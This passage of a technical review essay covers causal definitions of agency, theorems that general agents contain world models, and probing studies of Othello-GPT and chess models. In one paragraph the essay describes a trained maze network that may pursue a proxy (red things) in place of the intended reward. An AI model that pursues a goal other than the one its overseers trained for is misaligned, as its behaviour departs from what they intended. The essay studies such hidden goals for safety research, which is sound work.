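- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
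- An agent breaks ties in a fixed order, so it never switches between equally good rules for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows coming in.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The first assumption fails when two agents share a utility. If a robot helps a person and both pursue the same outcome, the procedure merges them into one agent. Two more theorems show that converting a diagram of decisions and utilities into a mechanism graph and back returns the original diagram, and that a round trip starting from a mechanism graph returns the original graph if every mechanism with an incoming arrow has a terminal one.

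The main theorem starts from a system of ideal agents and shows that the procedure will find them. It does not show that whatever the procedure finds is an agent, because the fourth assumption rules out in advance most things that only look like agents. Without the full set of assumptions, the procedure can still detect a decision if the experimenter can change what the best choice is and the system can respond. But Kenton and colleagues warn that it may then also label other things as decisions. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, a later version of the abstract, qualifies the claim to discover agents with the phrase "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

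### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is too cold. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room instead, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, and the heater will stay on as the room gets colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. In the comments on the post announcing the paper, a co-author extended this to reflexes. Human spinal reflexes would be different if humans had evolved under other conditions, so on this view a reflex gets its agency from evolution.

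A policy learned by reinforcement generally stops adapting once its weights are fixed. If the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped after training, the network generally keeps choosing as before, although training in the swapped environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the learned policy, in general, is not. They take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

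The conclusion is less helpful for finding latent agency, because the training process would pass the test almost regardless of what it produced. If we retrain a sequence model with an objective that rewards unlikely words, its predictions will change. The critic in the actor-critic example only makes predictions, and it already counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, any predictor taken together with its training would be an agent whose utility is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues don't say this, but it seems to follow from their definition. We still wouldn't know whether the network has goals other than accuracy.

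Retraining could also identify the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues' maze network might head for red things because every door it was trained to reach was red. If an experimenter moved the reward to keys and retrained, the new network would go to the keys, and the experimenter would conclude that the reward was the utility, even though the original network might still be heading for red things. The experiment shows what training selects for, which may differ from what the trained network pursues.

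To test the frozen network on its own, the experimenter has to give it information showing that the consequences have changed, and can do so only through its input.

### Adaptation within the input

Even with fixed weights, a sequence model may choose differently after a record of failures than after a record of successes, because the record is part of its input. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), which shares three authors with *Discovering Agents*, discusses this kind of learning. It uses Dennett's ranking of agents by how they adapt, which runs from evolution through experience and planning to learning from others. It suggests that language models probably belong at the highest level, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt, but it does not run the formal test on a language model.

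Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a bandit problem suggests how the test would work. In this problem, a player repeatedly chooses between several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The payout rate affects the reward in the first round, which affects the player's policy in the second. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph and merge the two rounds' mechanisms, we get a terminal arrow from the payout rate to the policy, so the player is an agent.

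This derivation does not require the player to store what it has learned in its weights. A frozen sequence model should therefore also count as an agent in the bandit task, if its later choices depend in the right way on the payouts recorded earlier in its input. This is an inference from the definition that Kenton and colleagues do not make themselves. It is consistent with their verdict on frozen policies, because the two cases use the word "policy" differently. In a frozen model, the function from whole histories to actions never changes, but the rule for the next choice, given the history so far, can change after every reward. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that any policy can count as fixed or adaptive, depending on which changes in behaviour we treat as adaptation.

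Jirpy, the maze-solving network, raises the same issue. Its input lists which squares connect, and so describes what each move would do. If we treat that list as a mechanism, jirpy adapts to changed consequences whenever it solves an unfamiliar maze, but if we treat it as an observation, jirpy applies one fixed rule to every maze.

A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from the right information in its input. Suppose one of two arms, A and B, pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and a model has learned from records of players who knew which arm was better and chose it 90% of the time. In those records, a choice of A is good evidence that A is better. Now the model plays for itself and happens to choose A. If it treats its own choice as evidence too, its probability that A is better rises from 0.5 to 0.9 before it has seen any payout, and a losing pull lowers it only to 0.79. If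 it treats the choice as an intervention, which is not evidence about the arms, the losing pull lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.30.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this mistake self-delusion, and compares the two ways of treating past actions in a bandit task with five arms, showing three runs of 20 choices for each. When the model treated its past actions as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and the three runs settled mostly on arms 3, 1 and 2 respectively. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more and settled on arm 1, the best arm, in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the same problem applies to language models, because their earlier output becomes part of the text they condition on. A language model that persists with a failing approach may therefore be mistaking its earlier output for evidence about the task, rather than being indifferent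 to the result.

A model could pass the test without planning. A one-line program that repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss also responds to payout rates. A thermostat with the extra rule "reverse the switch if the room keeps getting colder" would adapt to the rewired heater, but it would respond to changed consequences only in the one way its designer foresaw. A harder test would include many different kinds of changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) connects success across many environments with learning a causal model of them.

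### Choosing the variables

MacDermott and colleagues object that an analyst has to label each variable by hand as object-level or mechanism. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' post raised a similar objection, asking whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate that representation would have to be. A co-author of the post replied that the bandit derivation supplies the labels once the object-level variables of a repeated game are given. That answer is reasonable for a system that repeats the same task many times, but someone still has to choose the object-level variables.

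Another commenter, Roman Leventov, pointed out that the repeated-game account assumes policies change only between rounds. People can change their policy mid-round because of a single event, and other players can take this into account. The objection is probably even more serious for language models, because one sentence in a prompt can change how a model handles everything after it. That sentence is both an ordinary input and a change of policy.

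The choice of variables also affects what the procedure finds. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is its utility.

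Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' work to support the stronger claim that one plausible choice of variables can yield an agent where another yields none. All three thermometer graphs contain an agent and differ only over where its decision and goal lie, so they do not support this claim. In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors expected that merging variables would change the number of agents but not whether there were any, and admitted having no results on this. The frozen policy supports Abel and colleagues' claim better, because whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the training process is included.

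Some choices of variables are better than others, though. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* proposes that a variable is well chosen if changing it has the same effect however the change is made. By this standard, "the location of the cheese" is a poor variable, because moving the cheese reverses the mouse's choice only if the mouse can learn of the move. Distinguishing pre-policy from post-policy interventions fixes this problem. Whether to include a network's training process depends on which system we are asking about, so no similar refinement will settle that question.

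### More than yes or no

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the result is binary, and offer MEG as a graded alternative. The procedure draws an arrow if a distribution changes at all, so a mouse that went left 1% more often after the cheese moved would get the same graph as one that reversed completely. The proof excludes such cases by assuming perfect optimisers, but trained networks seldom optimise perfectly.

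In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how much performance it recovers, which changes in the environment it can handle, and whether it can follow a change in its goal. In the slipping-mouse example, a mouse that keeps going right after the cheese moves succeeds 30% of the time, and one that adapts fully succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that learns to go left in 80% of trials succeeds in 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62% of them, so it recovers 32 of the 40 percentage points it would have lost by not adapting.

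Speed is the most useful of these measures for a frozen network. A policy that needs retraining and a language model that changes its behavior after one sentence both adapt, but at very different speeds. An experimenter can test only changes that could be conveyed to the network in a single input, which excludes adaptation through retraining.

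## Recovering a world model from a policy

To adapt to slippery ice, a mouse needs some information about where its moves will take it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a system succeeds well enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer who sees only its choices can work out roughly how its environment responds to every action.

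Richens and colleagues start from a policy and its goals and find the world model. By comparison, planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model.

The result bears on an old argument in AI about whether intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. In 1991 Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by perceiving and acting, without learning explicit representations. Engineers have since built capable "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a model of the world.

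### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these simple goals, and its depth n is the length of the list. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the length of its longest list.

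A failure rate of δ means that, for every composite goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 45% of the time. The definition requires only competence, not consistent preferences or beliefs.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" in its strict sense, to mean an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P(s′ | s, a) with a bound on its error.

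The theorem states that if n > 1, the agent's policy fully determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the observer wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. The true probability is 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the agent a composite goal with two halves, and the agent can pursue only one of them:

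- Take action a now. Then go to s and try action a there N times, with s′ following at most k times.
- Take a different action, b, now. Then go to s and try action a there N times, with s′ following more than k times.

The agent's first action commits it to one half but makes no other difference, because the agent can always get back to s and has no time limit. The two halves therefore differ only in how many of the N tries must lead to s′, and an optimal agent picks the more likely half. With N = 10, the chances around the middle are as follows.

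| k | At most k of 10 tries lead to s′ | More than k do | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

The observer raises k one step at a time and notes where the agent switches from b to a. Here it switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, so it returns 0.65. The 0.7 estimate matches the true value exactly only by luck, because an optimal agent would switch at k = 7 for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. The observer uses only the agent's first action, so the agent never has to carry out any of these goals. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

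An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but δ limits how wrong it can be. Choosing a at k = 6 would give a success rate of 0.35, which is 54% of the best possible rate of 0.65. Choosing b at k = 7 would give 62% of the best possible rate. An agent with δ below 0.38 can't make either mistake, so it must still switch at exactly 7. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Each try adds two items to the goal (taking action a in s, then seeing what follows) and the first action adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. At δ = 0 the bound is √(0.42/20), or about 0.14, which equals the standard error of an estimate from ten real tries of the action.

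The bound shrinks as n grows for any failure rate δ below 1. It is the same for an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 201 as for a perfect agent at depth 21. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent able to achieve long-horizon goals, even with a high failure rate, must have learned a highly accurate model.

Rare transitions are an exception at any fixed depth. If action a leads to s′ only 1% of the time, ten tries will probably never produce s′. An optimal agent would therefore bet on "at most 0", and the observer would estimate the probability as zero. An agent can thus do well on goals of limited depth without knowing about rare events.

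### Goals one step ahead

The bound is useless at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem to find out whether this is a weakness of their method. They consider an optimal "myopic" agent, whose goals must all be met at the next step, and show that its policy puts no bound on any single transition probability.

A myopic agent only needs a list of the best action for each set of desired outcomes. Any such list is also optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, because every choice is equally good there. In that world, the probability of reaching s′ could be anything from 0 to 1, so we can't recover it from the list.

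The list still shows that if the agent takes action a when its goal is s′, then a is at least as likely to lead there as any other action. The agent needs this ranking of actions but not the probabilities behind it. A mouse that goes right to find cheese would make the same choice whether the chance of finding it there was 90% or 51%.

The two theorems leave out many ordinary goals. "Eventually reach this square" has depth 1, for which the first theorem gives no bound, and the second theorem covers only next-step goals. Jirpy, the maze-solving network, has goals of this kind. Neither theorem shows whether a network that can only travel to a named square must contain a world model.

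### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then used a simpler version of the algorithm to recover each agent's model from its choices.

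The average error fell with both experience and goal depth:

| Depth setting for the queries | Error after 500 steps of experience | Error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

At every depth and every amount of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals (δ = 1), so they never met the theorem's worst-case assumption and it guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models. The average error fell roughly as n^−1/2, where n is the greatest depth the agent could handle with an average failure rate of at most 0.04. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that a low average failure rate on long-horizon goals is enough for recovering a model in practice.

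The agents' design weakens this conclusion. Each agent built an explicit model from its experience and chose its first action by calculating which half of the goal was more likely under that model. The algorithm therefore recovered numbers that the agent had already used to make its choices. The error that remains at large depths is presumably just the error in the agent's own model of its environment. It fell fivefold when experience rose twentyfold, which is close to the usual square-root rate for estimates from samples.

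Richens and colleagues also discuss an altered version of the theorem that fits these agents better. If an agent is near-optimal according to its own beliefs, true or not, the algorithm recovers those beliefs. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, much as representation theorems such as Savage's attribute beliefs to anyone whose choices are consistent. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a world model that the agent already has. It doesn't test whether an agent built without one would come to contain one, which is the more interesting claim for latent agency.

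### Random, partly blind and less versatile agents

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that fully observes its environment, but real agents often act randomly and observe only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and separately shows that much simpler goals are enough for the result to hold.

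A random agent can hedge. Offered the two halves of a goal, it can choose each with probability one half, and it will then achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes therefore needs δ to be below 1/2. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose a than b, and the error after N tries is at most

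√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.7, ten tries and δ = 0, this is about 0.32, compared with 0.14 for a deterministic agent. At δ = 0.4 it is 0.49, compared with 0.19. The error still goes to zero as the number of tries grows, so an agent can't avoid learning its environment just by acting at random.

Cifuentes proves the same bound for agents that observe the state only imperfectly. The bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so an agent that never knows which state it is in would still have to contain an accurate model of its environment.

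This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent may not be able to see. A blind agent that moves at random will eventually reach s and take action a there as many times as the goal requires, though it won't know when it has done so. Each time, s′ follows with probability P. Moving at random works as well as any other strategy, so the only choice that matters is the agent's first action. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could recover in that case.

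The third result simplifies the goals. Ten tries have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and the original goals list each sequence under one half or the other. Cifuentes uses goals with just two sequences, in which s′ either follows r times in a row or fails to follow m times in a row. An optimal agent compares P^r with (1 − P)^m.

If P is again 0.7, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.34 and the chance of one failure is 0.30, so the agent goes for three successes. The chance of four successes is only 0.24, so the agent prefers one failure to that. An observer of these two choices can solve P³ = 1 − P and P⁴ = 1 − P to find that P lies between 0.68 and 0.72. This range is narrower than the one from the ten-try goals, and finding it takes goals of depth 9 at most. Cifuentes proves that the error falls in proportion to log n / n, faster than the n^−1/2 of the original bound.

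The shorter goals leave less room for the agent's mistakes in this example. Choosing wrongly between 0.34 and 0.30 lowers the agent's success rate by only about an eighth, so a fairly good agent might make that mistake. The ten-try goals, by contrast, gave the right switching point for any δ below 0.38. The proof covers only deterministic policies, and for imperfect ones it assumes δ < 1/2, although Cifuentes thinks the method probably works for any δ.

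### New goals and new environments

The agents in these theorems face new goals in a fixed environment, whereas Kenton and colleagues' tests kept the mouse's goal fixed and changed the ice or the cheese. An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), covers changing environments. It proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent able to control an outcome despite various disturbances must know something about what affects what.

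Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Their example is an environment whose state has two parts, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities describe how X and Y change together after each action, which is all an agent needs to plan for any goal. But the same probabilities would nearly always fit a world where Y affects X instead.

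Suppose X is a valve and Y is a pressure gauge. An agent that knows how the two move together can bring about any possible combination. If somebody jams the gauge, the agent has to know whether the valve will still open, and the transition probabilities for the old environment don't include that information. Adapting to changed consequences is therefore the more demanding test of a world model, provided the experimenter tries enough kinds of change.

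Both results are much stronger than their best-known predecessor, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret the policy itself as a model of the environment, since it assigns an action to each state. The usual summary of the theorem, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", relies on this interpretation.

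But a deterministic policy can assign the same action to every state. If one lever always returns a machine to its resting position, a regulator that pulls only that lever does as well as any other. It would count as a "model" of the machine, even though it contains no information from which to recover the machine's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues avoid this by requiring success at many goals, which a policy that always takes the same action can't achieve, and by defining a world model as something that predicts what happens next.

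### How much the choice of goals assumes

The goals in the proof are in effect bets on how many times a biased coin will land heads, so they are less like ordinary goals than the maintenance robot example suggests. Cifuentes makes the same point about the partially observed case, where the agent only has to calculate correctly which outcome is more likely. Achieving close to the best possible success rate on these goals is almost the same as knowing P. The theorem's premise, that the agent is competent at every composite goal up to depth n, therefore already contains much of the conclusion.

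The lack of a time limit also helps. If an agent were penalized for taking longer, the best way to pursue a bet would depend on how quickly it could return to s, and therefore on the rest of the environment. Cifuentes thinks such a penalty might make the result for partly blind agents false.

Richens and colleagues partly answer this. Their proof needs competence at only n goals for each transition, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would work as well. They may be right, but their simpler algorithm and Cifuentes's shorter goals also rely on repeated tries of one action. More ordinary goals may reveal less. If the maintenance robot attempts the repair instead of looking for an engineer, we learn that its chance of completing the whole repair is fairly good relative to its chance of finding the engineer. Many choices like this would narrow down the chances of success for whole courses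 of action, but it isn't clear that they would determine the chances for each step.

The extraction algorithm is the same for every agent and environment, and it only finds a switching point and divides. A policy that ignored the environment would give meaningless estimates, so any accuracy must come from the policy. This is an advantage over a trained probe, which might learn part of the answer itself. The observer still has to supply the list of states and a goal language that the agent can interpret.

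The observer also needs a reason to trust the estimates, because the algorithm returns a number for any policy, however bad. The guarantee depends on δ, which compares the agent with the best possible policy. For the betting goals, the best possible success rate depends on P, the quantity the observer is trying to find. Richens and colleagues could calculate that rate in their experiment because they had built the environment. Someone studying an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to argue for the agent's competence in some other way.

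Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the uniform guarantee. They prove that if a deterministic policy is not optimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the policy's failure rate exceeds δ.

The betting goals show how this can happen. Suppose an agent believes that P is 0.6 when it is 0.7. With ten tries and k = 6, it wrongly bets on "at most 6" and gets 54% of the best possible success rate. With 100 tries and k = 60, it wrongly bets on "at most 60" and succeeds about 2% of the time, while the other bet would succeed 98% of the time. One mistaken probability is enough to make the agent fail almost completely on a deep goal, even if it would never use that transition in practice.

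This weakens the claim that even a high failure rate implies an arbitrarily accurate model, because the imperfect agents that Lu and colleagues describe can't maintain any fixed failure rate as the depth increases. It doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth and also allows policies that remember the past.

Lu and colleagues propose examining an agent one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on the transition in question, such as a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n tries. For transitions where the agent's choices pass the test, and δ below 1/2, they prove that

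|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.7, ten tries and δ = 0, this gives about 0.045, which is much tighter than 0.14. But the second term doesn't shrink with more tries. At δ = 0.2 it leaves a possible error of 0.07 at any depth, while the bound of Richens and colleagues goes to zero as depth increases.

The test also takes the true transition probability as an input, and the agent passes if that value lies in the range implied by its choices. The test therefore checks whether an agent knows something the examiner already knows. This could be very useful for deploying a robot in a familiar factory. It is less useful for finding out what an agent has learned about a domain its examiners don't understand, which is one of the safety applications Richens and colleagues hope for.

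### Applying the result to language models

The result has rarely been applied to language models so far. The closest application is *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens, Orseau and colleagues, 2026), which proves a related theorem for partial world models. These models predict only the effects of affordances, which are actions likely to work in the present situation. For a robot, picking up a block is an affordance only when its hand is next to the block. According to the theorem, an agent that reliably achieves what it intends with its basic skills, across a range of tasks, must have a predictive model of what those skills do. For a language model, this is a more realistic conclusion than complete knowledge of an environment.

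In their experiments with a robot arm and blocks on a table, a language model picks out the affordances and predicts their results, and a search procedure uses its answers to choose actions. They report that this narrowed the search and earned higher rewards than using a full world model. But they ask the language model for its predictions directly instead of recovering them from its choices, so the experiments show that its predictions can be useful for planning but do not show whether its own behaviour depends on them.

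Running the extraction on a language model would be difficult. The prompt would have to describe a finite environment and a bet. Listing 1,024 sequences as a goal would be impractical, though one of Cifuentes's two-sequence goals would fit in a sentence. The model might also fail at the bets because it is bad at probability, even if it handles ordinary tasks in the same environment well. Its choices would then give a wrong estimate of what it knows about the environment.

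When the policy is a sequence model, the recovered world model may come from the prompt rather than from training. The agent in the theorem must choose its first action before it has seen any results, so it can't learn P by trying. But a sequence model's input may include a record of earlier tries, which could let it bet correctly without having learned anything about the environment in training. Jirpy is an extreme case because its input lists every connection in the maze, so training has to supply only the ability to use such a list.

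### Encoded in the policy or used by the network

Richens and colleagues state clearly that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easier to misread. A general agent needs a world model only in the sense that its policy must contain the information that determines the transition probabilities.

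An agent can have the information without using a model if it simply stores its choices. For the bets on P = 0.7, a table could contain "b" for every k up to 6 and "a" from 7 upwards. The number 0.7 appears nowhere in the table, and looking up a choice involves no prediction or comparison. The observer would still recover the same estimate as from an agent that did the calculation. The theorem doesn't require explicit representations, so it is compatible with Brooks's claim that agents don't need them.

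A table becomes less plausible as the range of goals grows. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With ten bets on each, a table would need 20,000 entries, while a model would need 2,000 numbers and some arithmetic. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no network could store an answer to each. A network that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This argument is good, but it depends on the limited size of networks and on what training tends to find, and the theorem includes neither.

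Even then, the compact system might not look like a model followed by a plan. A commenter on the LessWrong post *clarifying the agent like structure problem* sketches an agent that repeatedly adjusts a plan without ever storing a current best model of the world. The commenter expects it to arrive at the same plan as an agent that first builds a model and then searches, although it would generally need more computation. The argument relies on modelling and planning both being forms of gradient descent, and it is not a proof. It still illustrates how two systems can behave identically while only one of them has a separate world model.

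Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This goes slightly further than their theorem. On any one input, the activations only have to determine one choice, such as "take b" in the bet with k = 6. The observer recovers P by combining the network's answers to several different goals, so the information might be spread over many runs and never appear in a single one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe would find transition probabilities in one set of activations, and a failure to find them there would not refute it.

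To show that a network uses a world model, researchers would have to change the model inside the network and see whether the network's choices change to match. Spies and colleagues did something like this when they switched on a missing connection in Terry and it wrote a path through the wall. Richens and colleagues warn that such evidence risks being circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to interventions assumes that it has a causal world model. The warning has less force when the experiment measures the response instead of assuming it, because the network could have failed to respond, as Stan often did.

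## World states inside sequence models

A policy can encode facts about its environment that never appear in its activations on any single input. Board games are convenient for checking whether such facts do appear, because the moves so far determine the position, so a researcher always knows which position to look for. A network trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves never sees a board. If its activations represent the position, it must have learned to compute it during training.

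### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Squares can change hands many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but doesn't directly show which player holds them.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 squares, with no information about the rules or the shape of the board. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained without any games that began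 with one particular move still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for an untrained network. A probe with an extra non-linear layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, but on more than 25% when used on the untrained network, so the probe alone can't account for the result.

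To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, and left the list of moves alone. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing ones. Scored against the edited boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, over 1,000 positions. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

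Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a fixed weighted sum that picks out "mine" cannot also pick out black. Linear probes for the new categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for black, white and empty. Editing the model's board representation also became simpler, because adding one vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc (0.10 errors on average) or erase one (0.02).

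The finding holds across several architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and that the models had learned very similar board features.

### Reading a chess player's skill

A model trained to predict random legal moves has little to learn beyond the rules. Games between people contain more structure, but Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 of them, and the Othello network trained on them made illegal top predictions 5.17% of the time. Karvonen (2024) suspected that the problem was too little data and, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, written out character by character.

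The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in a network with random weights. Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations. This raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

Predicting a person's next move also requires some idea of how well the person plays. A probe could tell players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the random network. To change the skill level, Karvonen took the average activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones. He then added this vector to the network's activations,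 or subtracted it from them, while the network played against the chess program Stockfish on a weak setting.

| Start of the game | Win rate, unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row is more relevant to agency. The skill probe classed 99.4% of games that began with random moves as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the network was predicting weak players' moves in these games, and that adding the vector restored much of its ability. If so, the network could have played much better moves than it did. If a system chose moves because they win, we would expect it to use its full ability however badly the game had begun.

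### Beliefs about a hidden state

In chess and Othello the record of moves leaves no doubt about the position. In many other settings a predictor gets only hints about the state that is producing its data. The best it can do then is maintain a belief distribution, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state, and update it after every item. If η(s) is the present probability of state s, the update after item x is

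η′(s′) = Σ_s η(s) P(x, s′ | s) / P(x),

where P(x, s′ | s) is the chance that the source produces x and moves from s to s′, and P(x) is the total probability of x under the present beliefs.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. The source has three hidden states, which correspond to whether the 0, the 1 or the random bit comes next. An observer who starts watching partway through initially gives each state a probability of one third.

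If an observer sees 1 and then 0, the update rule makes the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. An observer who sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit is next. Both observers give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. But if it is 0, the first observer knows that a 1 follows, and the second knows that another 0 follows. A predictor that merged the two beliefs because they agree about the next symbol would have to guess the symbol after it.

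This is why training only to predict the next item can reward keeping information that the next item doesn't require. A network that passes everything forward through a single running memory provably must keep this information to make the best possible predictions. A transformer can go back over the whole sequence at each step, so Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that transformers keep it too.

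Researchers trained small transformers on sources with three to five hidden states, then used linear regression to read the belief distribution over those states from the activations. For one source with three states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced it. The pattern held on inputs left out of the regression and collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input.

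Another source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, but the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in the next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that do not affect the next-symbol prediction.

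Unlike the Othello researchers, Shai and colleagues did not edit the network's activations, so their results do not show that the network uses these beliefs. They also say they don't know whether it contains a mechanism for updating the beliefs. For natural language, the belief distribution would have far more dimensions than the activations, so a language model could hold only a compressed version of it.

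### Two routes to the same intersection

Probes and edits examine one input at a time, whereas Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared different inputs that lead to the same state. They turned Manhattan taxi journeys into sequences listing the origin, the destination and the compass direction of each move. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on shortest paths, on shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, or on random walks.

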